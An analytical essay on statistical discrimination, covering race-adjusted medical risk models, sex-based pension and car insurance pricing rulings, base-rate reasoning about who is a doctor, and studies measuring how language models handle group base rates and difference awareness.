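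The race-adjusted model also gave Black participants without a reported family history 38% higher odds of cancer than similar white participants. This corrects for a higher base rate, but the study does not show how much of the improvement came from this correction and how much from changing the weight of family history. A hospital can benefit from better predictions without knowing the source of the improvement, but it needs to know the source before it can fix the underlying cause. If poor records are responsible, it should ask patients more carefully about their relatives. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that the completeness of this information varied by race, sex and language.

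The adjustment is easier to defend than the kidney multiplier because it accounts for a known weakness in the data and extends screening to more of the people whose risk the simpler model underestimated. But if doctors began to record family history equally well for everyone, a model that still ignored it for Black patients could become harmful because it would miss those at high risk.

### Practice and rules in 2025 and 2026

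American kidney guidance still recommends equations without race, and transplant hospitals still have to check whether newly listed Black patients are due a correction. The American Society of Transplantation supported the switch to these equations in 2021, but in July 2025 its board decided to keep its statement of support for historical reference only, according to the society's *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*. That decision does not by itself mean the society has changed its view.

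*CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation for laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without the multiplier for Black patients. This version keeps estimates accurate for the majority, but it had the largest error for Black participants in Inker and colleagues' comparison. The federation also recommends using cystatin C more often, which would help Black patients most.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that guide patient care. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, and The National Law Review notes that the department named race-adjusted kidney equations as a possible source of bias. Health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs. This requirement is weaker than the bans that some laws place on pricing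 insurance by group.

Providers had to comply with the rule by May 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reports that by then the department had new priorities, was reorganising, and had taken some of its guidance offline, so it was unclear how strictly it would enforce the rule. Both the old kidney equation and the colorectal cancer model use race as an input, so a hospital that checks only for race could not tell a harmful adjustment from a useful one. To do that, it would have to compare each tool's predictions with patients' measured results and check who gains or loses treatment.

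## Pensions and car insurance priced by sex

Courts in the United States and Europe have forbidden pension and car insurance prices that differ by sex, but they did not find that the statistics behind those prices were wrong. Critics of the kidney multiplier, by contrast, could argue that it was inaccurate.

### The Los Angeles pension fund

Women live longer than men on average, so a pension that pays the same amount every month costs more to provide to the average woman. In the early 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid men and women of the same age, salary and length of service the same monthly pension, but it took 14.84% more from the women's pay to fund it. Some of the women sued. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Department had broken Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers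 from discriminating by sex.

Justice Stevens, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that women live longer as a class. But Title VII protects "any individual", and many women die before the average man does. Such a woman takes home less pay throughout her career and gets no extra benefit in retirement. If women lived four years longer on average, and lifespans within each sex followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, about 34% of women would die younger than the average man.

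The Department replied that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. Stevens answered that insurance always makes better risks subsidise worse ones. Unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married workers, for example, because married people tend to live longer, and "nothing more than habit" makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. The Department was also inconsistent, because it charged men and women equally for a death benefit that is worth less to people who live longer. And if accurate averages could justify unequal pay by sex, they could also justify unequal pay by race, since a white baby born in 1973 had a life expectancy 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby.

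Chief Justice Burger dissented, joined by Justice Rehnquist. He argued that an employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but nobody can find out in advance when she will die. In his view, a reliable average is as close to individual treatment as a pension fund can get, given "the unknowable length of each individual life". Justice Blackmun, who voted with the majority but did not adopt its main reasoning, also thought it unrealistic to demand individual assessment in insurance.

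The dissenters were right that a fund can't give a person's own lifespan any credibility weight while it is collecting contributions, because there is no record of it yet. But the fund can learn other things that affect how long someone will live. Stevens suggested that men smoking more might explain a significant part of the gap in lifespan between the sexes. Burger answered that the average for each sex already includes the effect of smoking and everything else. That is true of the total cost, but the Department still charged a woman who smoked heavily more than a man who had never smoked.

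The U.S. Supreme Court did not order refunds, partly because sudden large payments could have harmed pension funds that had relied on the old practice. It also doubted that the women should get back the whole difference because, as it explained in a footnote, a common rate would have been lower than the women's contributions but higher than the men's. If everyone earned the same and men paid $100, women would have paid $114.84, and a common rate of $102.47 would have raised the same total. At that rate, men would have paid 2.5% more and women 10.8% less.

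The ruling left employers free to save an equal sum for each worker and let retirees use it to buy pensions on the open market. Burger pointed out that insurers in that market could still price pensions by sex. In *Arizona v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) extended the ban to employers' plans that took equal contributions but paid women smaller monthly pensions.

### The Test-Achats ruling

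A 2004 European Union directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums, but let member states allow differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life insurance, and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

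The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women with different risks are not in comparable situations, so insurers may treat them differently. The Court replied that the directive was based on the assumption that they were comparable, so an exception with no end date could defeat its purpose. This argument is narrower than the one in *Manhart*, because it depends on what the EU had already promised and gives no reason why sex is a bad basis for prices.

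Advocate General Juliane Kokott, whose role was to advise the Court before it ruled, had made a fuller argument in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (Kokott, 2010). She accepted that insurers may assess risk by group, since they often cannot make exact forecasts for individuals. But she thought they were using sex as a convenient substitute for things that are harder to record, such as work, diet and drug use. She compared this to pricing health insurance by skin colour because skin cancer risk varies with it, which she thought the EU could never allow, even if the statistics were sound.

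She had to explain why insurers may still use age, which people cannot choose either, and she noted that age changes while sex normally does not. This matters because a driver charged more for being 18 will pay less at 40, whereas under the old system a woman received a smaller annuity (a regular income bought with a lump sum) for as long as she lived.

JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) reports that the European insurers' federation defended the price differences as based on solid actuarial evidence and warned of higher prices for several groups. The German insurers' association commissioned a study that predicted an 11% rise in young women's car premiums, according to Insurance Post's *Young women could see 11% rise in car premiums*. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, calls the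 ruling a sharp turn from the traditional view that insurers could use almost any criterion that actuarial science supported.

### What happened to car premiums

British car insurance premiums differed most by sex among new drivers. According to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011), the average premium before the ban was £728 for men and £655 for women. Among drivers aged 17 to 20, it was £2,976 for men and £1,694 for women.

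Price-comparison websites published the first estimates of the ban's effect within weeks. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported, using MoneySupermarket figures, that premiums had risen by £231 (22.1%) for women aged 17 to 19 and fallen by £184 (11.2%) for men of the same age. These figures imply that the gap shrank from about £600 to about £180. Typical premiums for older women had not risen. Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013) reported a much larger rise of 50% for women aged 17 and 18, and found that the gap between men and women of all ages had narrowed from 14% to 2%.

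Over a longer period the increase looked much smaller. Newcastle University (2016) cites a study by the website GoCompare of seven million quotes between November 2012 and November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. Without the ban, these women's premiums would probably have fallen too, so the ban probably cost them more than £9. If their premiums would have fallen by the same £146, it cost them about £155.

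None of these websites' figures include a comparison group of similar drivers unaffected by the ban, and the people asking for quotes may have changed from month to month. The figures are good evidence that young women's quotes rose relative to young men's, but weak evidence of the size of the change.

### When the car stands in for the driver's sex

A pricing formula that omits sex can still include factors that correlate with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow insurers to use such factors if they are true risk factors in their own right. An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it may not base car premiums on a driver's height or weight.

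When an insurer stops pricing by sex, even a legitimate factor can take on some of the effect of sex. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of men and women, and 75% of the men but only 25% of the women drive powerful cars. A woman with an ordinary car costs £300 a year in claims. Being a man adds £100, and having a powerful car adds £50. If the insurer drops sex and calculates the average cost for each type of car, the surcharge for a powerful car doubles to £100, because most drivers of powerful cars are men.

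| Pricing method | Surcharge for a powerful car | Men's average premium | Women's average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and car | £50 | £437.50 | £312.50 |
| Car only | £100 | £400 | £350 |
| Estimate the effect of sex, then average it out | £50 | £387.50 | £362.50 |

The last method comes from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The insurer estimates the effects of sex and car separately, then charges everyone the same £50 for sex, halfway between the costs for women and men. Men still pay more on average, but only because of their cars. The insurer has to record each customer's sex, and its prices follow actual risk less closely than if it had dropped sex from the formula. A company that cares only about accuracy will therefore prefer to drop it.

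Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared the two methods on about 37,700 contracts from a German car insurer. They used 2011 prices, from before the ban, so they were estimating its effect. For most ages, dropping sex gave nearly the same prices as the Pope–Sydnor method, but the prices differed for young and old drivers, most of all for young women. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and women's 59, so the insurer could infer a good deal about a driver's sex from engine power.

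### Driving records and in-car monitoring

An insurer needs group averages less once a driver has a record. In Germany, insurers set a base price from facts such as age and location, then multiply it by a coefficient that depends on the driver's years without an accident. A new driver has no record, which helps explain why the ban affected teenagers most.

A driver's claims record reduces the effect of sex on that driver's price, but it also brings back a difference between men's and women's average prices when the insurer doesn't use sex. Suppose men average 0.15 claims a year and women 0.10, and the credibility constant k is 10. If the insurer uses separate averages, a man and a woman with identical ten-year records get forecasts that differ by 0.025, half the gap between the averages. If it uses the common average of 0.125 for everyone, those two drivers get the same forecast. But men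 as a group have more claims on their records, so after ten years their average forecast is 0.1375, compared with 0.1125 for women. This difference is also half the gap between the averages, and after thirty years it will be three quarters of it.

This gap is easier to defend because a man who has made no claims no longer pays for other men's claims, although luck still affects his record.

In-car monitoring can provide evidence much sooner by recording how someone drives. InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance* (2012) reproduces a press release in which the British motoring company AA said that the ruling would least affect drivers with monitored policies, because their premiums depend on their driving. The AA sells these policies, so its claim is partly advertising. Whether monitoring reproduces the gap between men and women depends on why the gap exists. If young men crash more because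 they speed or drive late at night, they will get worse scores on average, though a cautious young man will get a good one. If the device recorded everything relevant, adding the driver's sex to the score would not improve the forecast. If it missed something, such as how well a driver anticipates danger, sex could still improve the forecast, and an insurer would still have a financial reason to look for proxies for it.

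### True statistics and self-fulfilling ones

Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging individuals by group averages. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s, mainly to explain hiring. An employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be relies partly on the average for the applicant's group. Two applicants from different groups with the same test result can then get different offers, even if the employer dislikes neither group. Economists distinguish this from taste-based discrimination, in which an employer is willing to lose money to avoid certain people.

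Statistical discrimination can also create the difference it relies on. Suppose two groups are equally able, and 60% of the people in each would pay for training if it raised their expected earnings by £6,000, including 10% of each group who would train anyway. Employers use a test that 80% of trained and 20% of untrained people pass, and they hire anyone who is more likely than not to be trained. The job pays £10,000 more than the alternative.

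If employers believe that 60% of group A have trained, an applicant from that group who passes has an 86% chance of being trained and gets the job. Training raises the chance of passing by 60 percentage points, which is worth £6,000, so 60% do train. If employers believe that only 10% of group B have trained, an applicant who passes has a 31% chance of being trained, so they reject everyone in the group. Training then brings no reward, so only 10% train. Both beliefs are accurate, but group B's low rate results from the employers' policy. If all employers hired the people in group B who passed, they would hire many untrained people at first, but group B would have the same reason to train as group A.

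Predictions based on sex are not self-fulfilling in pensions and car insurance. Taking larger pension contributions from women's pay does not make women live longer, and charging a young man a high premium does not make him drive badly. The case against using sex here must rest on other grounds.

### What treating people as individuals could mean

Lippert-Rasmussen has objected to the common answer that people have a right to be treated as individuals, because all evidence about a person works by generalising from others. Three past claims raise a driver's predicted risk only because other drivers with three claims went on to have more accidents than average. A medical test predicts a woman's lifespan only because of what happened to earlier patients. If generalising were the problem, insurers would have to ignore all of this evidence too.

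He suggests that treating someone as an individual means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include group statistics. By this standard, the pension fund's mistake was to use only sex. A fund that also asked about smoking and health could still charge women more if sex further improved the forecast. The standard fits Stevens's complaint that the Department considered no other factor, but not his conclusion, because Title VII would forbid the more careful fund's charges too.

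As Sabera explains it, Eidelson answers that respect for people requires giving weight to their autonomy. A decision-maker should consider how someone has shaped her life through past choices and recognise that she can still choose differently. This doesn't rule out statistics, and it requires only reasonable efforts to collect evidence about the person.

The pension fund arguably failed to give weight to people's past choices, since it ignored whether they smoked. But predicting that a woman will live a long time hardly denies that she can make her own decisions. Eidelson's account is a stronger objection to car insurance priced by sex, because an insurer that charges an 18-year-old man a high premium is predicting that he will choose to drive as other young men do. If he has no driving record, the insurer may have little other information to use. Pricing by sex is harder to justify if the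 insurer can offer him in-car monitoring at a reasonable cost.

Renée Jorgensen, whose account Sabera also discusses, treats the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. She sets three conditions for using predictions in criminal justice:

- The factors that predict an outcome must be under the person's deliberate control.
- They must be clear enough for citizens to criticise and reform them.
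- Any unavoidable extra burden must bring the person benefits that outweigh it.

Sabera applies Jorgensen's conditions to COMPAS. The first would probably exclude a defendant's postcode, but the tool also includes questions about how often people feel discouraged and whom they associate with. People seem to have more control over these, yet someone from a poor neighbourhood is more likely to have friends with arrest records. Sabera doubts that anyone can separate what people control from what they don't, and thinks the conditions wrongly allow courts to add punishment for predicted crimes.

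Jorgensen was writing about criminal law, but most of her conditions give a clear answer in the pension case. The higher charge for women fails the first condition because employees cannot control their sex. It easily meets the second because everyone could see the extra 14.84%. Whether it meets the third depends on when one measures the benefit. On the day a woman joins, her extra contributions buy extra years of expected pension, but if she dies at 66, they have bought her nothing. Burger judged the plan by the benefit a woman can expect when she joins, and Stevens judged it by what she actually receives.

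Jorgensen's first condition comes closest to explaining why the law forbids pricing by sex, but it would also rule out pricing by age or inherited disease. Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's accounts would allow pricing by sex in some cases. A law against it therefore needs a further reason, such as the long history of employers using generalisations about women to pay them less.

### Who pays for a ban

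Banning prices based on sex helps men who buy life or car insurance and women who buy annuities. Aseervatham and colleagues cite work by the consultancy Oxera showing that, before the ruling, women generally paid less than men for life insurance and young women paid less for car insurance, but women received smaller monthly annuity payments.

Prices can also rise overall. Oxera found that unisex car premiums in Belgium and the Netherlands were higher than the weighted average of separate premiums for men and women. Possible reasons include the cost of changing computer systems and a margin that insurers added because they didn't know how many men and women would buy. Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2013) accepts that some young men drive carefully and some young women recklessly, but questions whether a ban was the right response.

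A more serious danger is adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave because the common price is too high for them. The average risk of the remaining customers then rises, and so does the price. Economists disagree about how often this happens. It did not seem to threaten the Los Angeles fund, because employees had to quit their jobs to leave the plan. Drivers in Germany must have liability insurance, so they can avoid it only by giving up their cars. Men considering an annuity can keep their savings instead, so a common price is riskier for annuities.

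Cheaper insurance might also lead more young men to drive, so the ban could cause some additional accidents. A pension fund doesn't have to consider this risk.

Stevens's point about pooling is a good reply to the claim that everyone has a right to a price that matches their own risk. Insurance exists because people don't know what will happen to them. If a fund could predict every date of death perfectly and charged accordingly, each worker would be saving for her own retirement. But pooling alone doesn't determine which statistics an insurer should ignore. The same argument would let reckless drivers pay no more than careful ones, although charging reckless drivers more gives them a reason to drive better. The case for pooling is stronger for sex, because people won't change their sex in response to a higher price, and because the cost per person is small when many people share it.

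Insurers that charge men and women the same price can still use sex to forecast their costs. The European Commission allows them to use it to estimate total costs and decide how much money to hold in reserve. They need to do this because a common price depends on how many men and women are in the pool. If the Los Angeles fund had forecast men's lifespans for everyone and charged all its employees the men's rate, it would have collected about 2.4% too little.

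## Judging who is the doctor: base rates and moral criticism

An insurer that prices by sex makes some people pay more. Many people also object when someone uses a group statistic only to form an opinion, without charging or punishing anyone. Psychologists have studied this reaction by asking people who is more likely to be a doctor when a man and a woman have each performed surgery.

### What people estimated and what they condemned

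*People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) argues that the correct answer is the man. About two thirds of American doctors are men, and nurses perform some small operations, such as removing skin cancers. Performing surgery is therefore strong but inconclusive evidence that someone is a doctor, so under Bayes' rule the base rate should still affect the answer.

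Of 199 people in the first study, 93% said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They then read that "Person X" considered the man more likely, and rated this judgment from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. The average ratings were between 2.1 and 2.4, where 4 is neutral. In another study, participants could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave an average of 4 cents if Person X had favoured the man and 10 cents if Person X had called the two equally likely.

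Participants were more willing to accept the same judgment about butchers, firefighters and construction workers than about doctors, and rated Person X only slightly below neutral for making it. Base rates don't explain the difference, because the share of men is about the same among butchers and doctors. The researchers suggest that people may apply norms of gender equality more strongly to high-status jobs.

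Other participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and gave their own estimates of the chance that each was the doctor. They then learned that one of the two had performed surgery and revised their estimates. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, which let the researchers work out what Bayes' rule implied for each participant.

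| Average chance that this person is the doctor | Man who performed surgery | Woman who performed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the surgery | 69% | 30% |
| Afterwards, by Bayes' rule | 88% | 72% |
| Afterwards, as participants reported it | 86% | 78% |

Participants combined their own estimates well, but their starting point of 69% was probably too low. It is close to the share of doctors who are men, but the other person in the puzzle is a nurse, and most nurses are women. If two thirds of doctors are men and seven eighths of nurses are women, the odds that the man is the doctor are (2/3 × 7/8) to (1/3 × 1/8), or 14 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Participants seem to have used the base rate for doctors and neglected the one for nurses.

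In the last study, 348 people first estimated the probability that someone who had spoken to air traffic control was a pilot rather than a flight attendant, and later judged Person X's statement about doctors. Their average estimate was 90% for a man and 68% for a woman, yet they gave Person X an average rating of 3.3. Even those who gave Person X the lowest possible ratings estimated about 92% for the man and 81% for the woman.

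### The same questions for two language models

Nykko Vitali and Mahzarin Banaji repeated these studies in 2026 with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* reports 420 responses from each model to the hospital puzzle, and another 840 from each in conversations that began with the pilot puzzle and ended with Person X. The human figures come from the earlier experiments.

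| | Humans | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that the man is the doctor, before the surgery | 70% | 73% | 67% |
| Average chance that a man who performed surgery is the doctor | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Average chance that a woman who performed surgery is the doctor | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Responses in which no nurses perform surgery | 35% | 99% | 100% |
| Median ratings of Person X's statement | 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 |

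In all 840 conversations, both models answered that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. Claude gave Person X the lowest possible rating for fairness and justice every time. In a version of the sharing game with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who said the man was more likely to be a doctor and 15 cents to one who said the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave them about 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

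Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show the same hypocrisy as people, in a stronger form. They had predicted that Claude would judge more harshly because Anthropic trains it on an explicit set of values, and it did. But the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that this training was the cause.

OpenAI released this version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so by late 2026 newer models have replaced both several times. Also, 840 answers from one model to a few nearly identical prompts are weaker evidence than answers from 840 people would be. Even the starting estimates changed with the order of the questions. Claude's median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 71% when the researchers first asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and 50% when they first asked about the man and woman.

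### When surgery screens off gender

The row about nurses is the most important in the table. Whether gender should affect the answer depends on how many nurses perform surgery, and even very small differences in that number can matter.

Suppose the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor, and 30% of doctors and 3% of nurses perform surgery. Doctors are then 10 times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, so learning that someone performed it multiplies their odds of being the doctor by this likelihood ratio of 10. If the man did it, his odds rise from 70/30 to 700/30, a probability of 96%. If the woman did it, her odds rise from 30/70 to 300/70, or 81%. In the next table, the figure for doctors stays at 30% and the one for nurses changes.

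| Nurses who perform surgery | Likelihood ratio | Man is the doctor | Woman is the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 88% | 56% |
| 3% | 10 | 96% | 81% |
| 0.3% | 100 | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| None | Infinite | 100% | 100% |

The last row assumes that only doctors perform surgery, so once we know that a person performs surgery, learning their gender does not change the probability that they are a doctor. Cao and colleagues call this the Markov condition and say that accuracy and fairness do not conflict when it holds. They think it does not hold for surgery because some nurses operate.

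The rate matters even more with the 93% starting point. If 3% of nurses perform surgery, a woman who has performed surgery has a 42% chance of being the doctor, so she is more likely to be the nurse. If 0.3% do, her chance of being the doctor is 88%.

GPT-4o and Claude almost always put the rate at zero. If the rate is zero, "equally likely" is the right answer and Person X's statement is false. It would also be reasonable to call the statement unfair, because Person X would be doubting a woman's job after the evidence had established it. The models may have been wrong about nurses, but that factual mistake would not make their answers hypocritical.

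Vitali and Banaji note the zeros and explain that a rate of zero makes the probability 100%. They criticise the models for reporting slightly less than that and for following a rigid rule, but they still treat Person X's statement as equivalent to the models' own estimates. The questions about nurses and Person X came up in separate conversations, so the models may not have relied on the same assumption in both. They probably did, because their answers about nurses were so consistent, but the experiment did not test this.

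### What is left of the charge of hypocrisy

The models would be hypocritical only if they had made the judgment they condemned, and in the hospital puzzle they hardly did. GPT-4o's average estimate was one percentage point higher for a man who had performed surgery than for a woman who had, and Claude's was one point lower for the man.

The gap was larger in the pilot puzzle. GPT-4o gave a man who had spoken to air traffic control a 98% chance of being the pilot and a woman 92%, while Claude gave 99% and 95%. But in more than nine out of ten responses, the models also estimated that no flight attendants speak to air traffic control, which implies 100% for both sexes. The models' estimates were therefore inconsistent, but the mistake was to let gender affect them at all. Each conversation also asked about only a man or only a woman, so the gap appears only when someone compares conversations,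 whereas Person X compared a man and a woman directly.

The other jobs provide better evidence that the models reject sound statistical judgments. Both models rated Person X well below neutral for saying that a man who had put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter than a woman who had. Base rates matter here because anyone can put out a fire, whereas surgery may be restricted to doctors. Suppose 1% of men and 0.1% of women are firefighters, and half of all firefighters but only 1% of other people have recently put out a fire. The chance of being a firefighter is then 34% for the man and 5% for the woman, so the models' low ratings for accuracy would be plainly wrong. This is not evidence of hypocrisy either, because the researchers did not ask the models for their own probabilities about firefighters.

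The charge fits people better, because about two thirds of participants in the hospital puzzle said that some nurses perform surgery, so by their own estimates gender was still relevant to judging who was the doctor. In the study that combined both tasks, Cao and colleagues found that 71% of people used gendered base rates in their probabilities but not when they chose which statement to agree with.

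The researchers also offer a defence of these people. Someone who says that the man is more likely to be a doctor might be a careful statistician or a sexist, and listeners may reasonably suspect the second. For example, if 10% of people are sexist and half of them would say this, while only 5% of everyone else would, there is a 53% chance that the speaker is sexist. This could explain why participants called the statement unfair, but not why they called it inaccurate, since a statement is equally accurate whoever makes it. Participants reacted the same way when Person X said "8 percentage points more likely", which counts against another possible defence, that "more likely" suggests a large difference.

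A better test would replace surgery with resuscitation, which the researchers used in one of their other conditions. Doctors and nurses both resuscitate patients, so doing it is little evidence of being the doctor. Someone who starts with a 70% chance that the man is the doctor should stay near 70% after learning that he resuscitated a patient, and should give a woman who did the same about a 30% chance. No plausible assumption about nurses would make "equally likely" the correct answer.

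### Whether an accurate belief can wrong someone

People might be right to condemn Person X even if the arithmetic is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief that fits the evidence can wrong the person it is about.

Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that in a society where jobs divide along racial lines, someone who knows the pattern can either use the stereotype and risk misjudging individuals, or avoid it and make less accurate predictions. She discusses the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman there gave him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. At that club, a Black man was more likely to be an attendant than a member.

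The base rate does not excuse the woman's mistake. Franklin later recalled that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. His clothes made his race irrelevant to whether he was an attendant, just as seeing someone perform surgery would make their gender irrelevant to whether they were a doctor, if only doctors operated. She used the statistic instead of the better evidence in front of her, so her belief was not accurate.

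Rima Basu thinks even a well-supported belief can wrong someone. She and Mark Schroeder imagine a man with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. He comes home from a reception smelling of wine that someone else spilled on his sleeve, and his partner concludes he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but Basu and Schroeder think she owes him an apology for the belief itself, even if she never mentions it. Basu makes a similar argument about a waiter who uses tipping statistics to predict that a Black diner will leave a small tip.

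If she is right, morality could require people to ignore good evidence. Supporters of moral encroachment try to avoid this conflict by holding that a belief needs more evidence when the moral stakes are higher, so a belief that would wrong someone may not be justified. Lara Buchak gives an example that helps explain the appeal of this view, although she draws a different lesson from it. A phone disappears from a room containing only a man and a woman, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The chance that the man took it is 10/11, or 91%. A 91% chance would be enough to conclude that a bus has already left, but most people would not conclude that the man is a thief.

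Buchak's own explanation is that belief follows different rules from credence, which is a degree of confidence such as 91%. She thinks statistics can justify a high credence without justifying the belief that he did it, and that blame requires the belief.

This distinction matters for Person X, who never said that the woman was not a doctor. If 3% of nurses perform surgery, Person X could consider both people very likely to be doctors, at 96% and 81%. A stricter standard for belief would not rule out those estimates. Sarah Moss extends moral encroachment to judgments of probability. She argues that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a particular person may be an exception to a statistic. Her version could apply to Person X, but it is harder to follow when a decision depends on the probability. A hospital that sets aside a patient's estimated risk of cancer still has to decide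 whether to test her, and it will need some other estimate.

Critics reply that an accurate credence does not by itself wrong anyone. Georgi Gardiner discusses someone who thinks a woman is probably an administrative assistant because most women at her firm are. She argues that the moral quality of this thought depends on the person's wider understanding. Someone who knows that the firm has refused to promote women has a different outlook from someone who thinks women are suited to the work, even if both assign the same probability. On this view, the fault lies in prejudice, careless reasoning or later conduct, and the standard of evidence does not need to change.

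The critics have the better case when a model only produces a probability and someone else decides how to use it. A system that turns the probability into a statement is easier to criticise. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google translating two Turkish sentences with the same gender-neutral pronoun as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." If two thirds of doctors are men, a translator that always writes "he" is wrong about the third who are women. Both sides of the philosophical dispute can object to this, because the translation states as fact something the statistic only makes probable.

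### Whether models recognise differences that matter

A developer could avoid such mistakes by training a model to treat all groups alike, but this causes other errors. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women. The paper uses the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. It found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models rewarded treating every group the same.

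They built eight new tests of 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them equally in the other half. Four of the tests are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, or when American law lets an employer consider religion. The other four depend on values. One asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American.

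Each test produces two scores:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, and W is the number on which it picks out a group when it should have treated both equally. A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always picks out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

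Wang and colleagues tested ten models and concluded that neither greater general ability nor existing methods of reducing bias were enough to solve the problem. Asking a model to remove bias could make it drop a correct fact about a group from its answer.

In an October 2026 reanalysis, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues dispute the cause. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They tested ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, on the four tests about values. Their method has the model first decide whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently, then answer with that decision in view. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, even though one of the rival methods showed the model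 two solved examples from the same test.

The improvement shows that changing the prompt can produce more answers that distinguish between groups, but it is weaker evidence that the models can identify when to do so. Exactly half of the questions call for different treatment, but in the first step Llama 3 8B chose it at least 98.9% of the time on every test. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97% of the questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always chooses different treatment will score well on difference awareness, because that score excludes the questions where equal treatment is right.

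Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' first-step decisions with correct or deliberately wrong ones. Correct decisions led to better answers on the tests about affirmative action and cultural appropriation, but whether the decision was correct made little difference on the two tests about harmful assumptions and offensive phrases. The researchers acknowledge that their method may move the shortcut to the first step instead of removing it.

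They found some support for their explanation in the smaller models, where they could measure individual neurons, the units that make up the network. Some neurons responded more strongly to an instruction to treat groups equally, and others to an instruction to distinguish between them. Without either instruction, the equal-treatment neurons were more active on over 70% of the questions in six of the seven models. Disabling either set reduced correct answers of the matching kind much more than disabling the same number of random neurons did. This suggests that these models treat groups equally by default, but the researchers could not test the three largest and newest models this way.

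An answer of "both the same" can also reflect a different moral view. In one test, the question is whether more effort should be made to increase the number of Black management analysts, and "no additional effort" counts as a wrong answer. Someone who knows the employment figures could still give that answer because they oppose affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute the values in these tests, and advise users to choose the tests that suit their purpose.

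The tests about facts avoid this problem and are closer to the question about doctors. Zhang and colleagues left them out because a wrong answer might only reflect missing knowledge. In the hospital puzzle, GPT-4o and Claude usually rated the man more likely than not to be the doctor before the prompt mentioned the surgery, so missing knowledge was not the main problem there. Researchers could check newer models the same way, by asking first for the base rate and then for a prediction that depends on it.

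## Language models given a described norm and conflicting examples

A language model can report a population's average correctly and still make a prediction that does not match it. One possible reason is that descriptions of people often mix what is usual with what someone considers good, and a model may respond to both. To separate the two, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented hobby called glubbing, which a model could not have learned about in training.

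### The glubbing experiment

The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. In one version more hours earned a better grade, in another fewer hours did, and in the control version the best grades went to hours close to 45. The researchers asked GPT-4 to report the average and to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours". They ran each version 100 times.

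| Hours with the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Average of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Close to 45 | 45.01 | 44.95 |

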